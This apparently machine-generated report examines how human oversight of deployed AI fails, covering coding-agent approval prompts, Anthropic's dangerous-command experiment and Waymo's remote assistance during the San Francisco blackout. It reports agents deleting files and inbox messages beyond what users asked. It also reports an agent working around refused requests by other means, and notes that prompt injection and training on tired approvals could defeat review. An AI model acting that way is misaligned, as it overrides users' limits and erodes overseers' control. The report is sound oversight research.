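# Security, privacy and reliability risks of human-in-the-loop AI after deployment

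## What a human in the loop does, and what is measured before release

A human in the loop is a person who checks, approves, answers for or corrects an AI system's work while the system is in use. Examples include a programmer who confirms each command before a coding tool runs it and a doctor who reads a scan next to a program's suggested diagnosis. Developers cannot predict every mistake such systems will make, but a person at the right point may stop one before it does harm. Human oversight has therefore become a common condition of release. The European Union's AI Act requires it for high-risk systems, and companies that offer chatbots tell their users to check the answers.

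AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out multi-step tasks, rely heavily on people. Pan and colleagues studied 86 deployed agent systems across 26 fields. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites their findings that 74% of the systems relied primarily on human evaluation and 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened.

### Four roles

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces the idea of a human in the loop to three older fields. In aviation, the human is an operator who must prevent unintended harm. In the debate over autonomous weapons, the human must authorise consequential acts, and in machine learning, the human's responses help train the system. Someone who uses an AI agent today may have all three duties at once, while also doing their own work. In practice, people carry out these duties in four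 roles, and they miss errors in different ways in each.

When a person's role is to approve actions, the system proposes a step, such as deleting a file or sending a message, and waits for permission. The person sees the proposal before anything has happened, so in principle they can stop a harmful step. But the system also generates a great many requests, which lead to approval fatigue, a decline in attention after many routine approvals.

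Some systems send a question to a person when they are uncertain. For example, a driverless taxi that cannot interpret a lane closure sends a query to a remote worker. The system's own uncertainty estimate determines when the person gets involved, so if the software misreads a scene without registering high uncertainty, it sends no query and nobody has a chance to correct the error.

*Judging advice.* The system recommends and the person decides, as when a doctor weighs a diagnostic suggestion or a patient reads a chatbot's answer. The person's review is useful only if they have some basis for disagreeing that is independent of the system.

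Data labellers watch, listen to or read material and mark what it contains, so that developers can train or test a model. This work improves later versions but does not help a user who has already received a bad answer, and it may expose that user's private material to strangers.

Some writers define "human in the loop" more narrowly. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes a person *in* the loop, who approves each decision, from a person *on* the loop, who monitors and steps in on exceptions, and a person *over* the loop, who sets objectives and reviews aggregate performance. Under these definitions, a remote worker who hears from a taxi only when it is stuck would be on the loop. The broad sense makes failures easier to compare, because a person in the loop and a person on the loop can both fail to notice a problem.

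### Deployment and three kinds of risk

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines "post-deployment" as the period after an AI system enters at least partial working operation, so a trial with a few hundred real customers counts.

Three kinds of risk matter once a system is in service:

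- Security: an attacker gets the system to act on the attacker's behalf, for example by prompt injection, which means placing text in an email or web page that the AI treats as an instruction.
- Privacy: personal information reaches people who should not have it, as when a contractor who labels video sees the inside of a stranger's home.
- Reliability: the system does its own job badly with no attacker involved, as when a coding agent deletes the wrong files.

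One incident can belong to more than one kind, since a hidden instruction may well cause a leak of private data. The person in the loop is a safeguard against attacks and plain mistakes, but in the labelling case the person's access to the data is itself the privacy problem.

### What a release metric measures

A release metric is a performance figure that a developer obtains before deployment, usually for the model alone. Most release metrics come from benchmarks. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) describes a benchmark as a set of test data and performance metrics that a community of researchers shares to compare models. The developer runs the model on questions that were not in its training data, compares the outputs with known answers, and reports the share that were correct. This is fairly cheap and easy to repeat, so developers can do it many times while they build a model.

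The figure measures how often the model is right under test conditions, not how often a doctor using it will be right. That can't be calculated from the doctor's and the model's separate scores either. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), committees of people scored 62.5% on a set of safety judgements and a model scored 65.3%, but they went wrong on different items. A person choosing between their answers could therefore have scored anywhere from just under 50%, by always picking the wrong side in a disagreement, to about 78 or 79%, by picking the right answer whenever either side had it.

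*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled more than 100 experiments. On average, a human and an AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 on Hedges' g, which expresses differences in standard deviations. Combining them helped when the human was the better one and hurt when the AI was. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) cites one decision task from that work in which people alone were right 55% of the time, people with the AI 69%, and the AI alone 73%.

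Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated their analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis*, using AI agents to find and code 420 papers, which yielded 1,955 effect sizes. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but again did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (g = −0.35). The second result rests on only 171 effect sizes, because most of the experiments never tested the AI by itself, and those that did may be unusual. Results also varied enormously between experiments, so the average is a poor guide to how any particular product will perform. But it does show that we can't assume a person with a model will score at least as well as the model alone.

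One remedy is to have people and AI systems solve the test tasks together. *UpBench* (2025) summarises Haupt and Brynjolfsson's proposal for these "centaur evaluations".

### Undetected errors

For a user, the errors that count are those that get past the check. If the person looks at every output, a simple formula gives their frequency:

**undetected error rate = model error rate × (1 − detection rate)**

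The detection rate is the share of AI errors that the person notices and stops. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model is wrong 5% of the time and its user catches 60% of the errors, so undetected errors make up 2.0% of all outputs. The developer then releases a model that is wrong only 3% of the time. If the user still caught 60% of the errors, undetected errors would fall to 1.2% of outputs. But if the user has come to trust the system and now catches only 20%, they would rise to 2.4%.

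| Model error rate | Detection rate | Undetected error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60% | 2.0% |
| 3% | 60% | 1.2% |
| 3% | 20% | 2.4% |

The release metric has improved by two percentage points, but the user is worse off. The break-even point is a detection rate of one third, above which the new model is still safer.

Many organisations review only some outputs, so the number of errors that reach users depends partly on which outputs they choose. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) derives the error rate among unreviewed answers as π(1 − R)/(1 − b), where π is the share of all answers that are wrong, b is the share of answers that are reviewed, and R is the share of all errors that fall in the reviewed group. If 50 of 1,000 answers are wrong, and staff review 200 answers that include 30 of the errors, then 20 of the 800 unreviewed answers are wrong, or 2.5%. However, R includes errors that reviewers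 may overlook. If they miss half of the 30, users receive 35 wrong answers in total.

Measured detection rates are scarce. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports one from a study in which 36 people completed small Python tasks with a coding agent. In some tasks the researchers had planted a defect that the automatic checks did not reveal, and the instructions warned that code could pass the checks and still be wrong. Participants resolved 28 of 71 such defects (39%). In 79% of the misses, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. The rate ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another, and from 17% among the six beginners to 57% among the seven advanced programmers, so the overall 39% cannot be assumed to hold for another product. Still, the results make it hard to defend assuming a rate near 100%, or relying on users'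 confidence instead of measuring.

Deployment plans are sensitive to the assumed success rate of human review. *READY or Not* (2026) proposes a test of whether a business agent is fit to deploy, in which the deployer must declare this rate. Lowering it from 90% to 80% raised the average share of cases that needed review by 23 percentage points. At 80%, no policy that left some cases to the agent could be more than 77.5% reliable, and 311 of 496 policies met their target only by sending every case to a person, which amounts to not deploying the agent.

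People can also add errors by overruling output that was correct. If they wrongly overrule a share *w* of correct outputs, the final error rate becomes:

**final error rate = model error rate × (1 − detection rate) + (1 − model error rate) × *w***

If the user of the better model above catches 20% of its errors but wrongly overrules 2% of its correct outputs, the final error rate is about 4.3%, compared with 3% for the model alone. A good system produces far more correct outputs than wrong ones, so even a small *w* can add more errors than the user removes.

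*Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) reports a lie-detection experiment in which a model told truthful from deceptive statements with about 90% accuracy, while people who had its advice were 76% accurate. To score that much lower, they must have reversed at least one in seven of the model's correct judgements. Most people are poor at spotting lies, so this is close to a worst case for human review.

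Telling reviewers to be more suspicious leads them to catch more errors but also to reject more correct answers. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) separates a person's ability to tell good advice from bad from their general readiness to accept advice, and suspicion changes only the readiness. Whether it improves results depends on whether the reviewer or the model is more accurate to begin with. Improving the ability to tell good advice from bad would be better, but that ability can be weak. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found that, on questions where the model had low confidence, people adopted its suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong. People who rejected a wrong suggestion found the right answer only 28.9% of the time, so noticing an error does not mean a reviewer can correct it.

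### Why detection may fall as models improve

The drop from 60% to 20% in the example was an assumption, but research from long before language models gives reason to expect some drop. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) wrote about chemical plants and flight decks where engineers had automated the routine work and left an operator to watch. Citing vigilance experiments from 1950, Bainbridge noted that after about half an hour, even a highly motivated person cannot effectively watch a display where very little happens. Operators also stop monitoring equipment effectively once it has worked acceptably for a long time. Making them keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing them.

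Two more of Bainbridge's points apply directly to advice from AI. Skills decay without use, so the operator who must take over in an emergency is out of practice. And if a company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator has no good basis for judging those decisions and has been given what Bainbridge called "an impossible task".

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews studies of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence that it is wrong. This bias leads people to miss problems the machine fails to flag and to follow its mistaken advice. The review found that it affects both novices and experts, and that training and instructions do not prevent it. Complacency, a related lapse in monitoring, appears when other tasks compete for the operator's attention, and simple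 practice does not overcome it. These findings cast doubt on safeguards that rely on a notice telling users to double-check.

Recent experiments offer some evidence on whether people check AI output more when they see more errors. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) gave 577 people a diagram tool that failed 10%, 30% or 50% of the time, and people who saw more errors used it less. The experiment measured use rather than checking, and its error rates would be too high for most products. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) provides closer evidence from data labelling, where it found that labellers missed a larger share of targets when targets were rare. In one of its studies, 10% of the items contained targets, and individuals missed more than half of them. Pooling more people's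 judgements did not reduce the misses in that study because the typical labeller was wrong.

The nearest real counterpart to the worked example comes from hiring. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua had 181 professional recruiters judge the mathematical ability of job applicants whose true test scores were on file. Some recruiters worked with an AI that was right about 85% of the time and others with one that was right about 75% of the time. They knew which AI they had. Those with the weaker AI spent longer on each application and judged more accurately. The difference in accuracy was statistically clear on a ten-point scale that combined each decision with the recruiter's confidence, but not on the decision whether to interview. Both groups beat recruiters who had no AI, and another group with a perfect AI did best. Dell'Acqua's mathematical model fits that pattern. It predicts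 that as the AI improves, joint accuracy first falls because people stop making an effort, then recovers once the AI is accurate enough that human help hardly matters.

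## Approval prompts in coding agents

Coding agents are the best-documented case of people approving an AI system's actions one at a time. A programmer may answer dozens or hundreds of requests in a day, and the software can record each request and answer. The evidence from 2026 includes one vendor's usage figures, a large experiment, a collection of accident reports and two studies of developers. Most of it suggests people stop only a small share of harmful actions at the prompt, though the share seems to depend heavily on the setting.

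### How an agent asks permission

A coding agent consists of a language model, which chooses each step, and an ordinary program called the harness, which carries it out. When a user asks the agent to fix a failing test, for example, the model outputs a request to use a tool, perhaps to read a file, edit it, or run a command in the shell (a text interface for controlling a computer). The harness runs the tool and returns the result to the model, which then makes its next request. Zhong, Liao and colleagues explain in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) that a session can include hundreds of these cycles, and that the agent works on the user's own machine with the user's own privileges.

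Permission prompts let users approve or reject a coding agent's action before it runs. In Manual mode, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, stops for approval before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network. In an example from Anthropic's documentation, the prompt for running a project's tests shows a short description ("Run the test suite") and the command (`npm test`). The user can approve the command, approve it and skip the prompt for later commands of the same form, approve it and leave later decisions to an automated check, or reject it. A user who rejects it can add a reason, which the agent takes into account as it continues working.

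Approval requests are frequent because each one covers so little. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compared 15 systems that ask for approval while they run, and found that most ask about single commands or calls. Even a small repair may involve installing a package, editing several files and running the tests two or three times, and each step can trigger its own request. Claude Code runs some read-only commands, such as listing a folder, without asking. Answering "don't ask again" also prevents some repeat requests, but the resulting rule matches the text of a command, so calling the same program in a different form can trigger another request. Claude Code also asks whenever it cannot fully parse a command, and agents often write long commands that they never reuse.

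An agent can instead ask the user to approve a whole plan. Devin, another coding agent, asks for approval of its plan before it starts and of the finished code at the end, so the user makes two decisions instead of dozens.

Approval prompts also show the command but not what it will do, a weakness that would remain even if there were few prompts. `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but a user who approves it authorises whatever code that file contains. Zhong and colleagues describe a project with a malicious component that reads the user's private login key during an ordinary build. The user would see the same build command with or without the malicious component, so reading it carefully would not help.

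### What users do with the requests

Anthropic reported in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts switched off, a setting users call "YOLO mode". Many users who keep the prompts have reduced them. As of June, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that allows some shell commands without a prompt. Many of these rules cover any Python program, which is close to allowing everything.

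The 97% approval rate cannot show whether many users click through by reflex, because most requests are safe. Anthropic took it as a sign that they do, which may be right. If one request in 200 were harmful (an invented number), a flawless reviewer would approve 99.5% of requests. Users who approve 97% refuse six times as many requests as that reviewer, but may still approve the harmful ones. Measuring how often users catch harmful requests requires other data.

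Users reject plans at 13 times the rate they reject single actions, which at least shows that they will push back on a proposal they have read and have opinions about. But they also reject plans because they want a different design or forgot to mention a requirement, so the 39% rejection rate is not a detection rate either. Approving a plan helps only if the agent follows it. Mitchell and colleagues cite interviews in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do.

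Sessions that start without prompts are easier to interpret, because the user cannot stop any action at a prompt. Some of these users may have taken other precautions, since Anthropic's documentation advises using this setting only in an isolated environment where the agent can do no damage. Anthropic did not report how many followed that advice.

### An experiment with one dangerous command

Anthropic also ran an experiment to measure directly whether people detect dangerous commands. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. They worked with the agent in a test environment and answered its permission prompts. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did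 no harm. Anthropic then compared the testers' answers with its automated check's decisions on the same commands.

The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and the check blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reported that the check blocked 800 commands that the tester had approved, while testers blocked only 6 that the check allowed. Therefore, both blocked 137 commands and both allowed 110.

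| | Check blocked | Check allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If a command ran only when both the person and the check allowed it, this rule would have blocked 943 commands, or 89.6%. The person adds about half a percentage point to the check's own block rate, and that gain required 1,053 people to answer every prompt in their sessions.

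The testers caught 6 of the 116 commands that the check missed, or 5%, compared with 15% of the commands it blocked. At their overall detection rate of 13.6%, they would have caught about 16 of the missed commands. The commands that got past the check therefore seem to have been harder for people too, and a person who catches mostly what the software already catches is a poor backup, even before their attention declines.

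Testers became less attentive as a session went on, blocking about 17% of dangerous commands early and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed flat. This is the clearest measurement of approval fatigue in the 2026 evidence, although Anthropic did not report whether it placed the dangerous prompt at random, and testers who got through 50 prompts may have been hastier to begin with. But fatigue within the session can't be the main problem, because about five in six dangerous commands got through even early on. Testers may have brought a habit of approving prompts from their ordinary work, not understood the command, or not cared much about a test machine.

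That last possibility is the most serious objection to the 13.6% figure. The testers had no code of their own at risk, and approving everything let them finish sooner. A developer with a live customer database would have more reason to read before approving. On the other hand, the testers knew they were being evaluated, which usually makes people more careful, and the command they saw was plainly dangerous. In real use, a dangerous command may look like the harmless build command above. These biases work in opposite directions, and I can't tell from the published results which is larger.

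Anthropic also had an interest in the outcome. It published the experiment in the announcement that made the automated check the default on several of its plans, and a low human score supported that decision. The announcement does not report how often the check wrongly blocked safe commands in the experiment. Software that blocked everything would have scored 100%, so the 89% alone does not show that the check is the better reviewer overall. None of this makes the human result wrong, and the gap is too large for moderate design flaws to close. But these limitations mean that 13.6% should not be used as a general estimate of how well people review an agent's actions.

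An independent experiment found a much higher rate. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without professional software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 everyday actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. People who approved or refused each action blocked about 60% of these seven. Automated review by a model blocked about 54%, so it had no advantage over people in this study, though it was a different check from Anthropic's.

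Several differences could explain the gap between 60% and 13.6%. Yan's participants judged plain descriptions of spending, sending and deleting, so they did not have to work out what a shell command does. They had also just practised on examples. They should have refused more than a third of the actions they saw, whereas Anthropic's testers saw only one such action in a whole session. That rarity probably made the testers' task harder, as it did for the data labellers, and the frequency of such actions in real coding sessions is surely closer to that in Anthropic's test.

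### Harm outside the laboratory

Anthropic's announcement also compares real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. All came from accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 on the severity of any harm and on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 meant damage to a live system, such as deleting rows from a production database. Serious harm (7 or more) that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of sessions with the automated check. The gap persisted at every severity level Anthropic tested.

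These users were doing real work, which answers the main objection to the tester experiment, but both percentages are shares of flagged sessions, which are not a random sample. Suppose the safety systems had flagged 1,000 of 100,000 manual sessions and 3,000 of 100,000 automated ones. Then 63 manual sessions and 72 automated ones would have contained serious harm, and manual approval would have been slightly safer. These session counts are invented, and the true ones could just as well widen Anthropic's gap. Determining which mode is safer would require the total number of sessions from which each flagged group was drawn.

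The users also chose whether to keep manual approval on. Someone about to change a live database may well keep it on for that reason. Such sessions would contain more serious harm however well the person reviewed them. The comparison is consistent with the experiment, but I would give it much less weight.

Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of agents misusing access to files, dated from February 2024 to March 2026. The reports cover 13 products, and most come from bug trackers. Of these reports, 158 involved confirmed harm, and the rest demonstrated an attack or described a weakness. In one case, an agent tried to delete a file named "~" and deleted the user's home directory instead, because the shell reads a tilde as the home directory. Among the cases where the report made clear whether the user could recover from the harm, 40% involved at least some permanent loss.

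The researchers sorted the causes by who or what had failed, and a report could have several. The harness contributed to 218 reports, the model to 168 and the user's review to 105. Within those 105, two different things went wrong:

- In 80 reports the user had arranged for actions to go through without a prompt. Zhong and colleagues attribute this to the burden of answering hundreds of prompts in a session.
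- In 31 reports there was a prompt, but it did not let the user see what would happen.

Some of the first group might leave prompts on if the agent asked less often, but that wouldn't help the second group, who needed to know what the command would change. The numbers add up to more than 105 because some reports involved both.

These reports don't come from a company defending a product change, but they can't be used to estimate how often reviewers catch a bad action. People post when an agent has wiped a drive but rarely when they have read a prompt and rejected it, so the reports include almost no cases where human review worked. They do show how review fails, and that it is seldom the only failure, since the model or the harness had usually gone wrong first.

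### What developers say they do

Two studies from late 2026 asked developers about their habits. One of them, *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), interviewed 18 practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permission. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. In addition, 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee was impatient because "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeats the purpose of a tool meant to save time. Another admitted to reading nothing when a deadline was three hours away.

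In the survey, 76.6% of developers said they check requests more carefully when the agent wants to write, delete or gain higher privileges. This is a sensible way to ration attention, and a 97% approval rate would not be worrying if developers reliably recognised dangerous requests. However, Anthropic's testers mostly failed to recognise even clearly dangerous commands. Nobody has measured the same people's claims and behaviour together, so it's hard to say whether the surveyed developers are more careful than the testers or only think they are.

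In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents in August and September. 64% of respondents said they often approve at least one of seven types of action without close review. The share for individual types ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for reaching the internet or connected tools.

In the survey, 61% of developers who carefully review most or all of the code an agent writes also often approve some type of action without close review, which suggests that the problem is not general carelessness. The figure for other developers was 67%, a difference that could easily be chance. Reviewers can return to finished code, but developers approving an action must predict its effects in the middle of other work, and the action may leave no trace in the code. Developers who inspected line-by-line lists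 of changes reported taking more care over four of the seven types of action, including destructive commands. Wu and colleagues suggest that such a list gives people something concrete to check.

Of the developers who had heard of a security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. Heavy users might hear about more incidents and approve more prompts, but the association remained after adjusting for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers of systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm also reported more approval without close review, for six of the seven types. A survey taken at one time can't show causation, and I doubt that hearing about incidents makes anyone careless. But the results give little support to the idea that warnings and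 awareness training would solve the problem.

Both studies rely on self-reports, and neither sample is representative. Wu and colleagues kept only 203 of 583 submissions after removing duplicates, suspiciously fast answers and suspected bots. They also note that approving a familiar, low-risk action without close review can be reasonable, so the 64% figure measures a habit that is not always a mistake.

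An interviewee told Salerno and colleagues about a problem that reading prompts more carefully would not solve. After the user refused several requests, the agent stopped asking and carried on by other means. The user could not tell whether the new approach respected the limits they had meant to set by refusing. A refusal blocks one command, but the user may have wanted to rule out every way of reaching the same result.

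### Does agent design erode oversight?

Mitchell and colleagues think the fault lies largely in how developers design agents, and that it gets worse with use. They write that "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent produces plans, explanations and actions faster than anyone can read them, so its user falls back on shortcuts, such as trusting fluent text or assuming that code is correct if it passes its tests. The user's own skills also decay, as Bainbridge warned would happen to plant operators.

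Approval prompts may create a feedback loop. Developers often treat a user's approval as a sign that the agent did well, and may use it to train later versions. A tired user is more likely to approve a confident summary that is easy to skim. Training on such approvals would favour output that discourages scrutiny, and the next version's users would review even less. Salerno and colleagues also warn about products that learn from past approvals, because someone who has pressed yes 50 times may be tired or in a hurry, and may not want the software to assume yes from then on.

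The evidence supports parts of this argument better than others. Coding agents do make many approval requests, and users do take shortcuts. But the drop from 17% to 5% happened within a single session, which is too fast for a loss of skill. It looks more like a loss of attention, which a break or a shorter session might reverse. Some of the evidence for lasting decline comes from studies of other activities, including one that measured brain activity in people writing essays with AI. The feedback loop is a hypothesis, as Mitchell and colleagues say.

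Mitchell and colleagues question whether people will adapt to agents as they learned to judge search results. They argue that a search engine's user has something to evaluate, whereas an agent's user has to authorise an action within a long plan already under way. They are more receptive to the argument that better tools would help, but say tools can't be the whole answer because explanations and logs also take attention to read.

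Mitchell and colleagues' proposals include breaks, rotation between tasks, and planting known errors to see whether the reviewer still catches them. The tester experiment used planted errors once for each person. An employer could use them routinely, although Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this would amount to workplace surveillance. They also propose letting the agent finish a unit of work before the reviewer checks all its changes together.

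Zhong and colleagues built a system that holds an agent's file changes in a separate layer until the user has seen what changed and accepts or discards it. A few actions, such as reading a password, still need permission beforehand because they can't be undone. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before (99%) and interrupted the user less. On 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, the agent noticed and reversed the damage in 8, leaving 3 for the user to catch in the final review. The trials don't show how often real users would catch such damage, which is what matters for oversight.

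Anthropic's data on experienced users somewhat support the view that people adapt. New users automatically approve every action in about 20% of sessions, and the share rises as they gain experience. But experienced users also interrupt the agent more often while it is working. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), an Anthropic report that The Greek Courier republished, found that new users interrupt 5% of turns and experienced users about 9%. A turn is one stretch of the agent's work in response to a message. These users may be watching the work as a whole instead of approving each step. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 57% of developers said they watch the agent's output and step in when needed.

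The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* interprets the same data more sceptically, noting that experienced users grant more freedom but do not intervene much more often. More than nine in ten of their turns still run without interruption. If experienced users also set more ambitious tasks, as Anthropic believes, each turn probably contains more actions, and interruptions per action may not have risen. Part of the shift to automatic approval may also just reflect the default settings, since Claude Code then asked about each action unless users changed the setting.

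Interrupting also protects against different errors. When Wu and colleagues asked developers why they step in, 65% said the agent had misunderstood the task or gone in the wrong direction, and only 34% said it was about to run a risky or destructive command. Someone watching can catch a wrong direction after several minutes, before much work is lost, but a deletion takes less than a second. Yan recounts that a safety researcher told an agent to confirm before acting, but it deleted messages from a real inbox and did not stop when told to.

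Anthropic has since moved further from step-by-step approval. According to its *Permission modes*, recent versions of Claude Code on every plan start interactive sessions with the automated check enabled. Anthropic warns that the check "does not guarantee safety" and should not replace review of sensitive operations. Users therefore make fewer but more consequential decisions, which ought to help if the main problem is that harmful requests are rare among hundreds of routine ones.

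In Yan's experiment, a third group set rules in advance to allow, forbid or ask about each kind of action. They saw about 11 prompts each instead of 18, but blocked 20 percentage points less overreach than the people who answered all 18. The rules let through only 15 of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead in this group. People approved the other 133 when asked.

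## Remote assistance for driverless taxis: Waymo

Coding agents ask for approval so often that many users stop reading the requests. Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, relies on people much less often. Its cars drive themselves and send a question to a remote worker only when the software finds a situation unclear. This avoids most of the routine requests that cause approval fatigue, but a worker must be free to answer each question and must answer it correctly. In San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's staff could not keep up with the questions. In Austin, Texas, about three weeks later, a worker gave a wrong answer.

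### From question to answer

Remote assistance means that people at a distance answer questions from a driverless vehicle without steering it. In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how they use it. Waymo's reply to Senator Markey (2026), signed by its head of operations, Ryan McNamara, describes the process:

1. The driving software meets an ambiguous situation, such as an obstacle in its lane, and sends a request. It may do this even when it could confidently proceed, because Waymo treats a second opinion as an extra safeguard.
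2. Waymo's system passes the request to a free agent who has a certificate for that type of task. Simple tasks include checking whether a passenger has left the car. Suggesting a path around an obstacle requires more training.
3. The software stays in control while it waits and keeps trying to resolve the question. Waymo says that it succeeds in the "vast majority" of cases before an agent answers.
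4. The agent answers the question or suggests a path.
5. The software compares the advice with what its sensors now show, then uses or rejects it. In a video that Waymo published in 2024, a car delays taking a suggested route because a cyclist is about to cross it.
6. The agent returns to a shared pool, and the next request may come from a different vehicle.

Agents do not watch the cars between requests and cannot drive them, though Waymo has a tool for moving a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph. Waymo said it had used the tool only in training. Tesla, which answered the same questions, lets its remote staff drive a car at up to 10 mph as a last resort.

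### Staffing, location and response times

Waymo gave Markey these figures in February 2026:

| | Waymo's answer |
|---|---|
| Agents on duty at any time | About 70 worldwide |
| Fleet | More than 3,000 vehicles in six US cities |
| Weekly service | More than 400,000 paid trips and 4 million miles |
| Sites | Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines, with about half the agents in each country |
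| Median one-way transmission delay | About 150 milliseconds from US sites, 250 from abroad |
| Average time from request to answer | "a matter of seconds" |
| Requests per trip or mile | Withheld |
| Incidents in which remote assistance played a part | Withheld |

Seventy agents on duty around the clock work a total of 11,760 hours a week. The fleet completes about 34 trips and drives about 340 miles for each of those hours, which is feasible only if most trips need little or no help. The fleet has about 43 vehicles for each agent on duty, though they are not all on the road at once.

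The request rate is the most important missing figure. Together with the time an agent spends on each request, it determines how busy agents are on an ordinary day and how large a surge in requests they could handle. Waymo told Senator Edward J. Markey that requests per mile had fallen over time, but called the numbers a trade secret. The other six companies didn't disclose their rates either, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Markey's office.

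Markey's office gave more attention to the agents in the Philippines, who need a local driving licence but not a US one, and to the longer transmission delay from there. The office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote *driving* dangerous, but acknowledges that nobody has established a dangerous level for remote *assistance*. An extra tenth of a second probably matters little when the agent takes several seconds to look and answer. Distance also doesn't explain either of the failures described below, since the delay in San Francisco came from a backlog and the agent who gave the wrong answer in Austin was in Michigan.

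Waymo also pointed to a 2025 audit of its remote assistance by TÜV SÜD, a certification company. The auditors spent several days at one site, examined training and daily operations, and confirmed that Waymo followed an industry guide to best practice. The audit is useful evidence about how Waymo prepares its agents for ordinary work, but it does not show how many requests they could handle in an emergency.

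### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco and put traffic lights out across the city. Waymo programs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but the software sometimes also sent an agent a request to confirm that it was safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, published three days later, reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the outage. It adds that a "concentrated spike" in confirmation requests created a backlog, and that slow answers added to the congestion.

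Fortune reported that some cars stopped at the edge of an intersection with their hazard lights blinking, and others stopped in the middle. One resident counted five outside his apartment. Waymo suspended the service on Saturday evening and resumed it on Sunday afternoon.

City officials described the consequences at a hearing on 2 March 2026. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) records that more than 1,500 Waymo taxis stalled at dark intersections or in traffic lanes. Fortune put the company's San Francisco fleet in the hundreds, so the 1,500 may include cars that stalled more than once. Someone had to retrieve a car manually at least 63 times, and the city's emergency crews moved at least two cars.

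At least three cars directly hindered emergency services. They delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them the substation fire that had caused the blackout. Waymo's telephone hotline for emergency crews should have let firefighters bypass the backlog by telling the company which car to move first, but the surge slowed the hotline too. City officials said that in one case Waymo took almost an hour to respond.

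Waymo apologised at the hearing but declined to tell the city's supervisors how long its cars had obstructed traffic, how many remote workers it had for each vehicle, or when it would have more capacity.

Philip Koopman, a self-driving car safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that this looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software fault. He thought Waymo should have suspended the service as soon as the cars began having trouble. The backlog supports much of this diagnosis, but the software also contributed. Waymo had designed it to request confirmation at signals it could often handle alone, and some cars waited in the road for a response. More staff would have shortened the wait, and better software would have sent fewer requests or moved the cars somewhere safer to wait.

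Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar who studies automated driving, considered several explanations in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*. The cars might have lost their wireless connection or rejected everything the agents suggested. Or the company's system for sorting and assigning requests might have received more than it could handle, which better fits Waymo's later account of a backlog. Smith also noticed that some cars were blocking others. An agent who handles each car separately may answer one that has nowhere to go while the car in front of it is still waiting for help.

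Waymo describes its system as Level 4 on the industry's scale of automation, which means that the car can bring itself to a safe stop without a human. Smith also said that a car that pauses in a live traffic lane while waiting for help, in a way that a human driver would not, arguably belongs at Level 3, where the system may need a person to take over. Waymo told Markey that its cars can find a suitable place to pull over if they lose contact with the agents, but some of the stalled cars evidently did not pull over while waiting for a slow answer.

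### How a backlog grows

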